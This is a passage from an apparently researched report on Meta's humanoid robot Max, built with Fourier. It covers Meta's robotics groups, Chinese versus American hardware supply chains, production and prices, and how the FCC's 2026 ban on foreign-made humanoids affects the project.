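The ARI team joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, which trains the Muse models, and works with Meta Robotics Studio, which develops humanoid technology. Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup* (2026) and Bloomberg describe the lab and the studio as separate groups that work together, but SiliconANGLE puts the studio inside the lab. Bloomberg and Quartz are probably right, because their accounts agree and Bloomberg had spoken to Meta. Bosworth's original robotics group was also part of Reality Labs, though Meta may have reorganised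 since.

Robotics Studio develops the robot, and the laboratory develops the models meant to control it. Bosworth told Heath that the two were already collaborating in 2025 on a world model that could simulate the movements of a dexterous hand. He added that Meta wouldn't have started on robots without the laboratory.

Neither group can work alone for long. A change to the hands or cameras may force the laboratory to make new recordings, and if the laboratory's model needs to know how hard the fingers are pressing, the studio has to find room for a sensor. For Max, both groups also had to settle such questions with Fourier's engineers.

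Muse's role in the robot is mostly inferred. The laboratory introduced its first large language model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Such a model could plan a household task, and perhaps choose the intermediate goals that people had to supply for V-JEPA 2. Nobody has reported which model controls Max's arms. Pal (2026), in *Meta is already working on its second-gen humanoid robot*, describes the project as exploring how to bring the Muse agent into homes, with a household launch still far off.

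### The robot Meta hadn't finished

In September 2025, Meta was building its own humanoid, which, according to Heath, employees called Metabot. There is no public evidence that it was completed or that it walked. Based on the available reports, Max is the first complete humanoid Meta has shown even to its own staff.

Metabot may have proved too difficult or too slow. It may have been only a pair of arms on a stand, which would be enough for work on dexterous hands. Or Meta may have dropped the name and continued the project with Fourier. We can't tell which from the reports, but in each case Meta seems unlikely to have had a good walking robot by the spring of 2026. With one, it would have had much less reason to base Max on three generations of Fourier machines.

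Meta probably lacked time more than talent. Marc Whitten, a former chief executive of the self-driving car company Cruise, led the group and had permission to hire about 100 engineers in 2025. Meta also recruited Sangbae Kim from MIT, where his laboratory built the Cheetah, a four-legged robot that runs and jumps. Jinsong Yu, who designed the software for Meta's prototype augmented reality glasses, postponed retirement to join. But the group had been working for little more than a year, and Fourier took about three years to get an early prototype to walk untethered. At that pace, Meta's group would have reached the same point in early 2028, although better tools and Kim's experience should have let it get there sooner.

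| What a household humanoid needs | What Meta had in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cameras, microphones and displays | Long experience with headsets and smart glasses |
| AI that understands requests | Muse Spark |
| AI that controls arms and hands | V-JEPA 2, other research and the ARI team |
| A sense of touch | Fingertip sensors developed for research |
| A computer on the robot | No robot computer of its own; Max uses Nvidia's |
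| Joints, legs and balance | Experienced engineers, but no finished robot known |
| Volume production | Experience with consumer electronics, but none known with humanoids |

Meta lacked its own computer for robots but might be able to develop one. SiliconANGLE points out that Meta has its own data-centre chip for running AI models and could, in theory, develop a low-power version for robots. For a first prototype, though, buying a Jetson Thor was clearly easier.

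Chen Jing told Liu and Tao that hardware manufacturing was a relative weakness of Meta's. That is too broad for a company that sells headsets and glasses, but it is fair for humanoids. Making glasses doesn't require joints that can carry 48 kilograms. Fourier had spent years developing the parts that the table shows Meta lacked.

### Earlier talks with robot makers

By February 2025, Meta had begun discussing its plans with at least two other humanoid makers, Unitree in China and Figure in the United States, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Reuters repeated this, citing Bloomberg, so it rests on one report. Nobody has reported what came of the talks.

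They concerned Meta's plan to supply technology for other companies' robots, and may never have covered who would build a prototype. Figure would have been an awkward partner because it develops its own AI. Meta knew Unitree about 16 months before work on Max probably began, so unfamiliarity with Unitree is unlikely to explain why Meta went to Fourier.

No report describes earlier talks between Meta and Fourier, but Wang is a possible connection. In 2024 his university group tested its headset control system on two humanoids, Unitree's H1 and Fourier's GR-1. He joined Meta only weeks before the project seems to have started, and Meta may have come to consider Fourier through him. It could equally be a coincidence, since the GR-1 was a common research robot and Wang's group knew the H1 just as well. No one has reported that Wang had any part in the choice.

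### What the Chinese job postings suggest

One reading of Meta's job advertisements in Shanghai in September 2026 and Shenzhen in October is that it is building up its own hardware skills. Liu and Tao report that the Shenzhen design job is in Robotics Studio and includes system integration. A company that planned to buy finished robots would have little need for someone to design them. Quartz also describes in-house humanoid hardware as a core focus of Meta's robotics work. On this reading, Max was partly a way to learn from Fourier, and Meta may need Fourier less for later robots.

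The other reading is that Meta is settling into dependence on partners. The Shanghai job is to develop suppliers, which usually means finding factories, checking their quality and helping them produce more. Meta would need such a person for as long as other companies made its robots. BigGo ファイナンス favours this view, suggesting that Meta's focus on software and reliance on outside hardware partners may be the most important signal for investors. This reading also fits Bosworth's comment to Heath that he didn't care whether Meta was the hardware manufacturer.

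The likeliest explanation seems to be that Meta plans to design its robots itself and leave the manufacturing to suppliers, as consumer electronics companies often do and as Meta roughly does with its headsets. This explains both jobs better than either of the other readings, because Meta would need design engineers and supplier engineers at the same time, preferably close to the factories. Two advertisements are thin evidence for a strategy, though. Meta does at least appear to take the work seriously, since it was recruiting for robots only months after it began cutting about a tenth of its staff.

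If Meta wants to own the design, Fourier's position is less secure than the start of Max 2 suggests. Meta could keep the proportions, the head and the lessons about hands, and ask another factory to build the next version. It is less clear whether Meta could do so without Fourier's actuators and balance software, which two new engineers wouldn't replace quickly.

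## How quickly Chinese and American companies develop humanoid hardware

Unitree can redesign an actuator and have a sample within weeks, while a Western humanoid company may need three months or more. That difference would have mattered a lot in a project as short as Max. Yet Chinese companies don't launch new generations of whole robots much faster than Figure does. China has a much larger lead in how many robots it makes and how cheaply it sells them. Neither country's humanoids do much useful work yet.

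### One design change, from drawing to test

Suppose Max's thumb is too weak to hold a full bottle, so the engineers give it a stronger motor. The new motor runs hotter, and it is wider, so the palm needs a new housing. Because it draws more current, it may also need another driver board and thicker cables. After a few days of redrawing, the engineers have a list of new parts.

Engineers can buy some humanoid parts from a catalogue. Chi and colleagues found that most standard parts for their small Berkeley humanoid ship within a week in both the United States and China. They could print the custom plastic parts within another week and assemble the whole robot in about three days. Location therefore makes little difference to how quickly engineers can build a plastic prototype with standard motors.

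Metal parts take longer. A workshop usually cuts a prototype housing from a solid block with a computer-controlled machine. This needs no mould, so the next housing can have a different shape, but it is slow. Figure needed more than a week to machine some of its parts, according to heise online's *Figure AI builds BotQ factory for mass production of humanoid robots*. A nearby workshop in Shanghai saves engineers time on getting a quote, discussing a corner that the tool can't reach, and waiting for delivery, although its machines cut no faster.

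Chinese companies save the most time on custom motors and gearboxes. In *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis put a Western humanoid company's wait for these parts at three months or more. The company spends weeks settling the specification, waits six to eight weeks for samples, then tests them and reorders. Unitree gets from a redesign to a sample in weeks. In China, suppliers are often a few hours away by train, and a sample can arrive the same day or the next.

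These are analysts' estimates, and they compare companies that are organized differently. Unitree designs its own motors and gearboxes, so it can change both without negotiating with two suppliers. The Western company in the example relies on suppliers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute much of its delay to the number of handovers between companies. An American company that made its own motors could save some of those weeks without moving to China.

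Once the parts arrive, a technician assembles the thumb and calibrates its position sensor. The engineers then measure its force and temperature and check for wear. Opening and closing a thumb 100,000 times at five seconds a cycle takes almost six days of nonstop testing, whether in China or the United States.

The first version is seldom right, so the time saved grows with each attempt. If one round takes three weeks near the suppliers and three months elsewhere, a team near the suppliers could try four thumb motors instead of one in the time Max took to build. Most of the reported changes to Max were simpler than a custom motor. For parts like a new head housing or camera mount, working in Shanghai probably saves days rather than months.

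American companies can get the same advantage by going to China. Knuhtsen and colleagues name three American start-ups, Sunday Robotics, Dyna and XDOF, that run their hardware teams there. Meta's long stay at Fourier's factory was therefore a fairly common way to develop a robot.

### The parts China supplies

Actuators account for about half of a humanoid's parts cost, and they are also where China's other industries help most. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives these ranges:

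| Part | Share of parts cost | Help from other industries | Where supply is tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40 to 60% | Electric cars use similar motors, power electronics, magnets and bearings | Some precision gearboxes, roller screws, magnets |
| Sensors | 10 to 20% | Cars and electronics use cameras and laser scanners | Force and touch sensors |
| Computer and control | 10 to 15% | Cars and electronics use similar chips | No standard safety-certified controller |
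| Structure | 5 to 10% | Existing factories can make most parts | Little |
| Battery | 5 to 10% | Electric cars use the same kinds of cell | Little |

Electric cars, drones and humanoids all use brushless motors, in which electronics switch the current through copper coils so that a rotor with permanent magnets keeps turning. The Berkeley humanoid, for example, uses drone motors. China assembled 31.3 million vehicles in 2024, and about 41 percent of them were battery-electric or plug-in hybrid. It also has more than 3,000 suppliers of drone components, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. These industries already make coils, magnets, position sensors and driver boards in larger quantities than any robot maker could order.

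Car suppliers are also moving into robots. An AgiBot executive says in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* that car-industry suppliers and listed companies made up about 60 percent of the suppliers AgiBot added last year. MERICS reports that the carmaker GAC puts batteries derived from electric cars in its GoMate robot, and that XPeng's Iron navigates with the company's self-driving algorithms.

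The United States has little to match this. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain*, a 2026 paper by Bethel, Christensen and other American robotics academics, reports that nobody in the country currently winds motors for humanoid actuators. Even robots assembled there depend largely on foreign motors, sensors and wiring. The academics want federal money for robotics research and manufacturing, so they have reason to emphasise the weakness, but Tesla's experience supports them. In April 2025 Elon Musk complained that Chinese restrictions on magnet exports had affected production of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife edge of US-China trade relations*. China mines about 69 percent of the world's rare earths and has 90 percent of the capacity for processing magnets, according to McKinsey.

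China is weaker at making some precision parts. Strain-wave gearboxes, which many robot arms use, contain a thin toothed ring that has to flex with every turn without cracking. Making one takes about 13 steps, including hours of heat treatment. The Japanese company Harmonic Drive spent decades perfecting the process. Its Chinese competitor Leaderdrive sometimes charges a third as much, but many in the industry still consider its gearboxes less reliable.

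Unitree largely avoids the problem by using planetary gearboxes, in which several small gears circle a central one. Many workshops can cut these gears with standard machines, and the gearboxes cost up to 80 percent less. They are also simple and therefore quicker to redesign, which probably explains a good part of Unitree's speed. An American company could use the same design.

Another gap is in precision screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, for example to extend a robot's leg. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90 percent of the special ball screws used for precise positioning in robots, according to MERICS. MERICS also cites a Chinese ranking of competitiveness in key components that gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. China's advantage is that a robot maker can find nearly all the parts nearby, cheaply, and in versions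 good enough for a prototype.

### What it costs to do without Chinese suppliers

The Berkeley robot offers the most transparent price comparison because Chi and colleagues published its full parts list with American and Chinese prices. The parts cost $4,312 in the United States and $3,236 in China, so an American buyer pays a third more.

Little of the cost difference comes from advanced technology. The motor in the larger actuator costs only $5 less in China, but the bearings cost $4 instead of $23. Across the whole robot, actuator bearings account for about $370 of the $1,076 difference. Aluminium bars for the frame cost $3 in China and $39 in the United States. The computer, the battery and the motor drivers are cheaper in the United States.

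This comparison measures what an engineer saves by shopping in China, not the cost of avoiding Chinese manufacturers, because an American online shop may be selling Chinese bearings. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* comes closer to measuring that cost. It estimates that one common type of robot arm would cost about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as an identical arm in China.

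The best-known estimate for a whole humanoid, from the bank Morgan Stanley, is about $46,000 in parts with Chinese suppliers in 2025 and nearly $130,000 without them, as quoted in the investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026). RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) gives almost the same figures and connects them with the second generation of Tesla's Optimus. Optimus depends on costly gearboxes and screws, so it gains more from cheap suppliers than a simpler robot would. The result also depends on how strictly the buyer excludes China, since a Japanese motor may still contain Chinese magnets.

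The three comparisons give ratios of 1.3, 2.2 and 2.8. The ratios rise as the comparison moves from where an engineer buys parts to who makes them, as one would expect if much of what Americans buy already comes from China. The highest ratio is also the least certain, and it would probably fall if other countries built up their own production, since suppliers outside China now make many of these parts in small numbers.

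### The time between generations

Even if Chinese companies can redesign parts several times faster than American companies, launch dates show a much smaller difference in how quickly the two replace their robots.

| Company | Launches | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree | H1 (August 2023), G1 (May 2024), R1 (July 2025), H2 (October 2025) | 9, 14 and 3 months |
| AgiBot | A1 (August 2023), A2 (August 2024) | 12 months |
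| Figure | Figure 01 (March 2023), Figure 02 (August 2024), Figure 03 (October 2025) | 17 and 14 months |
| Tesla | First Optimus prototype (September 2022), Gen 2 (December 2023), V3 (2026) | 15 months, then at least two years |

Unitree's short intervals are mostly between different kinds of robot. The G1 is smaller than the H1 and didn't replace it, and the R1 is smaller and cheaper still. Unitree took 26 months to follow the full-size H1 with the full-size H2. That interval would be shorter if the H1 was released in 2024, as Knuhtsen and colleagues say, but probably still longer than the 14 months between Figure's last two robots. AgiBot's 12 months and the 10 to 15 months between Fourier's main humanoids are similar to Figure's interval. Tesla is the only company that has clearly been slower, and only since the end of 2023.

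So the gap is smaller than people commonly claim, at least for successive versions of one robot. Besides waiting for parts, engineers have to write software, test for wear and prepare production, and a nearby supplier does little to speed up that work. *Physical AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that batteries, motors, sensors and actuators improve far more slowly than software, which is true in both countries.

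Launch dates are a crude measure of development speed. A complete redesign and a new shell each count as one launch, and companies choose the dates partly for publicity. Launch dates also leave out improvements to robots already on sale, such as the active cooling Unitree added around the G1's pelvis in October 2025 without renaming the robot.

Some evidence of very fast progress doesn't show up in launch dates. Chan reports in *China powers the humanoid robot revolution* that a humanoid from a team linked to the phone maker Honor ran the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds in April 2026. The fastest robot a year earlier had needed two hours and 40 minutes. Running 21 kilometres is a hard test of motors, cooling and batteries, so a threefold improvement in a year is remarkable. However, the improvement came from competition among many teams, and running doesn't require working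 hands.

New companies in China and the United States reach a first prototype at similar speeds. According to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *EngineAI taking orders for ‘worker robot’* (2025), Zhao Tongyang founded the Shenzhen company EngineAI in 2023, and it showed its first full-size humanoid in autumn 2024. Zhao had previously led XPeng's humanoid programme. The American company Figure started in 2022 and had a robot walking in 2023.

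China has far more companies developing humanoids than the United States. More than 140 Chinese manufacturers released over 330 humanoid models in 2025, according to industry ministry figures that Chan cites. For a customer like Meta, which wanted a robot it could adapt, having so many models to choose from may matter more than the speed of any one manufacturer.

### Output and prices

Chinese companies pull far ahead of American ones in volume production. MERICS counts 12,800 humanoids made in China in 2025, about 90 percent of the world total. It cites a report on shipments, so the figure probably leaves out robots that companies built and kept. *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, gives almost the same number, 12,868, for sales by the main Chinese companies. It estimates that Figure, Tesla and Agility Robotics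 sold about 150 each.

The figures for 2026 are much larger but much less consistent. The research firm IDC counted more than 19,000 humanoids shipped by China in the first half of the year, or 77.9 percent of the world total (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026). An industry committee reported more than 40,000, or 97 percent (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

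IDC's count is more believable than the higher one because a second firm's figures support it. AgiBot says it shipped 9,700 humanoids in those six months and had 43.1 percent of the world market by Counterpoint Research's count, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That implies a world total of about 22,500, close to the 24,400 implied by IDC's figures. The higher count may include simpler machines that the research firms leave out.

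China's industry ministry also gives a figure of more than 40,000 robots, but this covers production up to the end of June and may include earlier years. The ministry expects production to exceed 100,000 this year, according to *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang, 2026). If the 40,000 were all made in 2026, factories would have to make about 50% more robots in the second half of the year than in the first. If some were made in earlier years, production would have to speed up even more.

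China's share of humanoid production may fall from its 2025 level. TrendForce forecasts in *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) that China will make nearly 70 percent of this year's humanoids. That would still be more than twice as many as all other countries combined.

Prices have fallen along with this growth. Unitree's G1 now sells for about $13,500, according to Bethel and colleagues. Knuhtsen and colleagues report a price of $27,300 before tax, probably for a better-equipped version, down from more than $50,000 within the past year and a half. They estimate that its parts cost $8,976, so Unitree could cut the price much further and still make money on each robot.

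Full-size robots cost more. In December 2025 EngineAI's T800 started at 180,000 yuan ($25,000), LimX Dynamics' Oli at $22,000, Dobot's Atom at $27,000 and Unitree's H2 at $29,900. These prices are for basic versions, and hands or development software can add a lot. MERICS puts the average Chinese industrial humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, or about $42,000 to $69,000. It lists Boston Dynamics' Atlas, an American competitor, at more than €120,000.

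Tesla hopes eventually to sell Optimus for about $20,000, but Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to Leverage EV Experience and Chinese Partners to Ace Humanoids Market* estimates that each V3 costs more than $60,000 to make in late 2026. The new hands, with 22 degrees of freedom each, account for nearly a fifth of the parts cost. Tesla sold roughly 150 robots in 2025, and its suppliers are expanding in China and elsewhere to support its plan for 20,000 a week, or about a million a year.

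### How Figure built its own factory

Unlike Meta, Figure builds its own robots, in a factory called BotQ. Figure's *BotQ* says the company brought manufacturing in-house to control the building process and the robots' quality. Its engineers spent eight months developing the process, and the first production line can make up to 12,000 robots a year.

The company needed a different robot for this. Figure 02 was a prototype, and Figure machined many of its parts from solid metal. According to The Robot Report, machining works well for prototypes and very precise parts but is too slow and expensive in volume. Figure redesigned nearly every component for Figure 03, including the actuators, motors, sensors, batteries and electronics. It removed parts and assembly steps, and replaced much of the machining with casting, injection moulding and stamping. Parts that had taken more than a week to machine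 now take 20 seconds to make in a steel mould.

Making parts this quickly requires a mould. Figure says its tooling required a significant upfront investment, but not how much. If a mould costs $50,000 and reduces the cost of a part from $500 to $5, it pays for itself after about 100 robots, which makes sense for Figure but not for the few prototypes Meta needed. A mould also makes design changes expensive. An engineer who wants a wider thumb housing can send a machine shop a new drawing, but a factory with a steel mould may have to pay for another one.

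The investment has begun to speed up Figure's production. In a later post, the company reports that it went from making one robot a day to one an hour in less than 120 days and has delivered more than 350. At one an hour, a line running day and night would make about 8,800 robots a year.

AgiBot has built more robots while doing less of the manufacturing itself. It took more than two years to build its first 5,000 robots and six months to build the next 10,000. That is about 55 a day, more than twice Figure's best rate. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that AgiBot still relies on other manufacturers for production and sometimes for final assembly. AgiBot attributes its faster production to new suppliers with mass-production experience.

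AgiBot's forecasts deserve more caution. In the summer it expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots this year, but by September it had made only 20,000 in total, according to Global Times. To ship even 40,000, it would have to make at least 20,000 more in about three months.

Figure would find AgiBot's method hard to copy in the United States, where there are few suppliers to rely on. McKinsey notes that some robot makers build their own actuators only because they can't find a suitable supplier. Luna Sun's *Tesla can’t make Optimus robot for US$20,000 without China, humanoid experts say* lists Figure and Tesla among the companies that bought many of their actuators, joints and ball screws in China. That was during the 2025 tariff dispute, and Figure says it has since set up an entirely new supply chain for Figure 03.

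One advantage Figure has over a partnership is that it does everything itself, so its AI researchers can ask for a camera in the palm and their colleagues can design it into the next hand. Bethel and colleagues think American developers could stand out by designing hardware and software together, because Chinese manufacturers make parts cheaply but seldom design them alongside the software that will control them.

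### From production to useful work

High production figures don't mean that humanoids are doing much work. The founder of UBTech, one of China's leading humanoid makers, says that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". MERICS, which quotes him, adds that most of the robots are in small trials with limited tasks, and that they struggle to assemble cables or insert small parts. His estimate is credible because a manufacturer has little reason to understate what its products can do, but it isn't tied to a specific task or date.

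MERICS cites a Chinese securities firm's calculation that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan if it replaces a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and the buyer wants the money back in two years. A robot half as efficient as the worker would have to cost no more than 80,000 yuan, which is less than half the price of the cheapest T800. If it worked two shifts a day, the buyer could pay 160,000 yuan, but only if the robot rarely broke down and needed nobody to watch it.

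Most buyers don't yet expect this kind of return. Bethel and colleagues report that universities, research institutes and individual developers buy 74 percent of Unitree's humanoids, while industry buys only 9 percent. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, so about 500 went to industry. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that at most about 250 of those went into productive trials or regular use. According to MERICS, the main users of Chinese humanoids also include training centres, where people operate robots to record data for AI models.

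AI companies are customers too. Nvidia, Apple and Meta have bought hundreds of G1s for research, Knuhtsen and colleagues report.

Researchers can put up with faults that would make a robot useless in a warehouse. With its arms bent, the original G1 could carry two or three kilograms for only two or three minutes before its motors overheated, and then needed up to an hour to cool down. Two years later, the G1 can carry five kilograms for 10 to 15 minutes. When moving lighter loads, plastic bins of two to four kilograms, it runs for about as long and then has to stop for five to ten minutes. Research customers paid for much of this improvement by buying the robot before it was good enough for a factory.

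Knuhtsen and colleagues calculate that such a robot can already move bins for less than the $30 an hour a human worker costs. But they assume that a person controls the robot remotely all the time, as is still the case in most of these trials, so the saving probably depends on paying the operator less than the worker.

The best recent evidence of progress comes from Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer in Nanchang. From 23 to 28 June 2026, eight AgiBot robots worked day and night on a tablet production line, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. They loaded and unloaded devices to within a millimetre and sorted good ones from faulty ones without a mistake. If they never stopped, they worked about 1,150 robot-hours in total, far more than in a staged demonstration.

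These are AgiBot's own figures, and they don't include how many tablets the robots handled per hour, how often a person had to help, or how fast human workers do the same job. The trial therefore supports the claim that humanoids can work reliably at a fixed task for several days, but it can't show whether they are still half as efficient as people. Loading tablets is also an easy task, because every tablet has the same shape and arrives in the same place.

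AgiBot needed about four months to get its first workstation running, longer than Meta and Fourier took to build Max. It can now set up another in one or two weeks. AgiBot probably spent most of those four months adapting the robots to the task, since it was already producing them by the thousand.

A home offers little of that repetition, because every kitchen is different and people move things around. Gao Yang, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Chan that fully autonomous household robots are not very viable in the near term. Robots in homes need to be more dexterous, safe in contact with people and better at understanding cluttered rooms. Fast suppliers can help Meta get better hands and softer joints, but they can't shorten the work of teaching a robot to use them in an unfamiliar kitchen.

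## The American ban on new foreign-made humanoids

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped authorising new humanoids made outside the United States. Meta and Fourier were probably still building Max at the time. The FCC regulates radio equipment, and a company generally can't import, advertise or sell a robot without FCC authorisation. Meta can probably continue its research with Fourier, but it couldn't sell American households a robot from Fourier's factory unless the Pentagon approved it.

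### Why a radio regulator can ban a robot

A household robot needs a network connection, in practice through Wi-Fi or a cellular modem. A badly designed transmitter can interfere with other radios, so most electronic devices need authorisation before they go on sale, as the FCC (2026) explains in its fact sheet on the ban. For a device with a transmitter, an accredited laboratory usually tests a sample and a certification body reviews the results. The applicant must also certify that the device is not on the Covered List, the FCC's list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security.

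The list originally named companies, starting in March 2021 with five Chinese makers of telecommunications and surveillance equipment, including Huawei and ZTE. In December 2025 the FCC began listing whole categories of foreign-made products, first drones and then, in March 2026, routers. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) added robots and power inverters. It does not name Fourier, so the company avoids the extra restrictions on companies named in the list.

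On 27 July, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a national security determination. The law requires the FCC to list the equipment in such a determination, so it had to add robots, and Meta would gain little by lobbying it for an exception.

### What the ban covers

Lawyers at the American firm Wiley Rein set out the full definition of an "advanced robotic device" in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). A robot has to meet every condition, and Max almost certainly does:

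| Condition | Max |
|---|---|
| Can move on the ground | Has legs |
| Works at a distance from a human operator, on commands or sensor data | Yes, whether an AI model or a remote operator controls it |
| Weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock | About 48 kg |
| Has a sensor that perceives its surroundings | Cameras |
| Has a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second | No published figure, but an AI agent's body would need one |
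| Runs software that controls its movement, data collection or remote operation | Has motion-control software |

The FCC interprets this definition broadly. In August it updated its published questions and answers to say that warehouse vehicles that only follow fixed paths may also count, according to Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

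The ban excludes medical devices and powered walking aids, so it should not affect Fourier's exoskeletons and other rehabilitation machines. It also excludes stationary robots for industrial or medical use, so Max's arms and hands would probably be exempt if Meta bolted them to a bench. Meta could then work on grasping in California while Fourier worked on walking in Shanghai.

A robot counts as "foreign-produced" under the ban if it would not qualify as a domestic product under the Buy American rules for government purchases. To qualify, the robot must be made in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65 percent of the cost of all its components, according to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029.

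Components from allied countries count as foreign, just as Chinese ones do. The Munich company Agile Robots, whose small humanoid might otherwise be an alternative to Fourier's, therefore faces the same ban if it builds the robot in Germany. Switching to a European partner would not solve Meta's problem, although the Pentagon might be more willing to approve the European robot.

### Older models and conditional approvals

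The ban does not apply to models the FCC authorised before 28 July. Companies can keep importing and selling them, and customers can keep using the ones they own. Manufacturers can also fix security flaws and update the software until at least 1 January 2029, under a waiver the FCC issued on the same day as the ban, but they can't change the hardware without a separate waiver. If the GR-3 was authorised in time, for example, Fourier could keep selling it in the US, but couldn't sell a version with Max's head under the same authorisation. Nobody has reported which of Fourier's humanoids, if any, were authorised in time.

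A new foreign-made model needs what the FCC calls a conditional approval. Only the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, can grant one for a robot. Applicants have to disclose their ownership, where their components come from, and where the design and onboard software were developed. They also have to submit a plan for manufacturing in the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment, and report on it quarterly. The Pentagon can withdraw approval from an applicant that breaks its commitments and permanently bar it from reapplying. The deadline for applications is 1 January 2028.

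K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) quotes the determination behind the ban, which describes the approvals as help for producers "while they work to onshore manufacturing". So a promise to keep American customers' data on American servers would probably not be enough. Meta would also have to promise an American factory, or find a supplier that would build one.

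American companies can evidently get approval for products they make abroad. About a month after the FCC listed foreign-made routers, models from Netgear, Adtran and Amazon had received conditional approvals, according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). Meta might find approval harder to get, because its robot, unlike a router, would have cameras and hands, and a Chinese start-up would have largely designed its body.

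### What Meta could do with Max

The ban does not affect a prototype that stays in Shanghai, which needs no FCC approval because nobody is importing it or selling it in the United States. Meta's engineers can travel to the factory, as Li-Chen Miller did, and test the robot there, though this is inconvenient for the AI researchers in California.

Bringing a prototype to a Meta laboratory is the least certain case. The import rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces as they stood in February 2026, let a company import up to 4,000 unauthorised devices of one model for testing or product development, as long as it doesn't offer them for sale. Each generation under development counts separately, so Max and Max 2 would have separate allowances.

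It is unclear whether a robot on the Covered List can use this exception. In its July 2026 order, the FCC restates its 2022 decision that listed equipment could not use exemptions from the authorisation requirement, but acknowledges that the import conditions do not distinguish between listed and other equipment. It calls this a loophole and proposes limiting imports of listed equipment for testing and product development to 40 units per model.

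A few prototypes are probably legal to import under the existing rules, since the FCC would hardly need to reduce the limit from 4,000 to 40 if it were already zero. Meta would still be wise to ask the FCC first. Even a limit of 40 should be enough for research. Nvidia used only 88 hours of recordings from a real GR-1 in GR00T N1's general training, and 40 robots could record that much in under two and a half hours.

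Switching the robot on is a separate legal question because, as the Wiley Rein lawyers point out, American rules forbid operating a radio device without authorisation, with limited exceptions. A test in Meta's laboratory seems more likely to qualify for an exception than one in an employee's kitchen, where Meta will eventually need to test a household robot.

We don't know whether Max has ever been in the United States. Meta demonstrated it to employees in late August, a month after the ban, but published accounts don't give the location. Meta could have shown it in Shanghai, imported it before 28 July, or relied on the exception for test devices.

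A consumer robot made by Fourier is a much simpler case. Without a conditional approval, Meta could not import it for sale, advertise it or sell it in the United States. It could still sell the robot in other countries that allowed it, but that would be an unusual way for an American company to launch one of its most ambitious products.

### Assembling the robot in the United States

Meta might instead buy Fourier's parts and assemble the robot in the United States. The ban does not list robot components separately, so Meta could import an actuator or a leg. But the import rules treat a nearly complete device as a complete one, so shipping a finished robot without its outer covers would not avoid the ban.

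The harder part is the Buy American cost test. If $D$ is the cost of the American components and $F$ that of the foreign ones, the robot passes when

$$\frac{D}{D+F} > 0.65.$$

Suppose Max's components cost $10,000 in China and actuators account for half of that, the middle of McKinsey's range for humanoids. If Meta kept the Chinese actuators and bought everything else from American manufacturers at the same prices, the American share of the component cost would be 50 percent, too low for the robot to pass.

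American components cost more, though, which helps the robot pass. SemiAnalysis estimated that a robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States. At that ratio, the other $5,000 of components would cost $11,000, or 69 percent of the new $16,000 total. The robot would pass until the end of 2028 and fail in 2029.

Nvidia's computer could change the result again, because it counts as foreign if Nvidia has it made abroad. If the computer is foreign and accounts for an eighth of the original cost, foreign components come to $6,250 and American ones to $8,250. The American share is 57 percent, so the robot fails even under the lower threshold.

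Meta would therefore probably have to replace at least some of the Chinese actuators, although nobody in the United States currently winds motors for humanoid actuators. In government purchasing, officials generally look at where a manufacturer made each component, not where its parts came from. By that standard, an actuator assembled in Texas around a Chinese motor might count as American. It is unclear whether the FCC would accept this for robots, and a company that relied on it would have to certify in its application that the robot was not foreign-produced.

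Sidley notes that the ban's test depends on where the manufacturer builds the robot and what the components cost, not on who designed it. Meta could therefore legally sell a robot based on Fourier's drawings if it built the robot in the United States with enough American components.

### The ban came after Meta had chosen Fourier

If the usual estimate of the schedule is right, Meta had chosen Fourier by about June, before the ban existed. Meta could still have anticipated a ban, because those on drones and routers were already in force. It also sells electronics that need FCC authorisation, so its lawyers presumably follow these rules closely.

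Work on Max 2 began in September, more than a month after the ban. Meta also advertised its jobs in Shanghai and Shenzhen after the ban, so it evidently still wanted Chinese hardware partners. That makes sense if Max 2 is for research, or if Meta expects to move production later or win an approval, but much less sense if Meta planned to import Fourier's robots for sale soon.

Meta has not publicly explained how it would comply. The Information lists the FCC among the subject tags of its report on Max, so the ban was probably part of the story. Meta's closest answer is a spokesperson's remark that the work is mainly for internal research, the use that the ban affects least. That may fully describe Meta's intentions, but it would be sensible for the company to say so even if it had other plans. If Meta wants to sell a foreign-made successor, it has about 16 months from the start of work on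 Max 2 to apply for approval.

### The case for the ban

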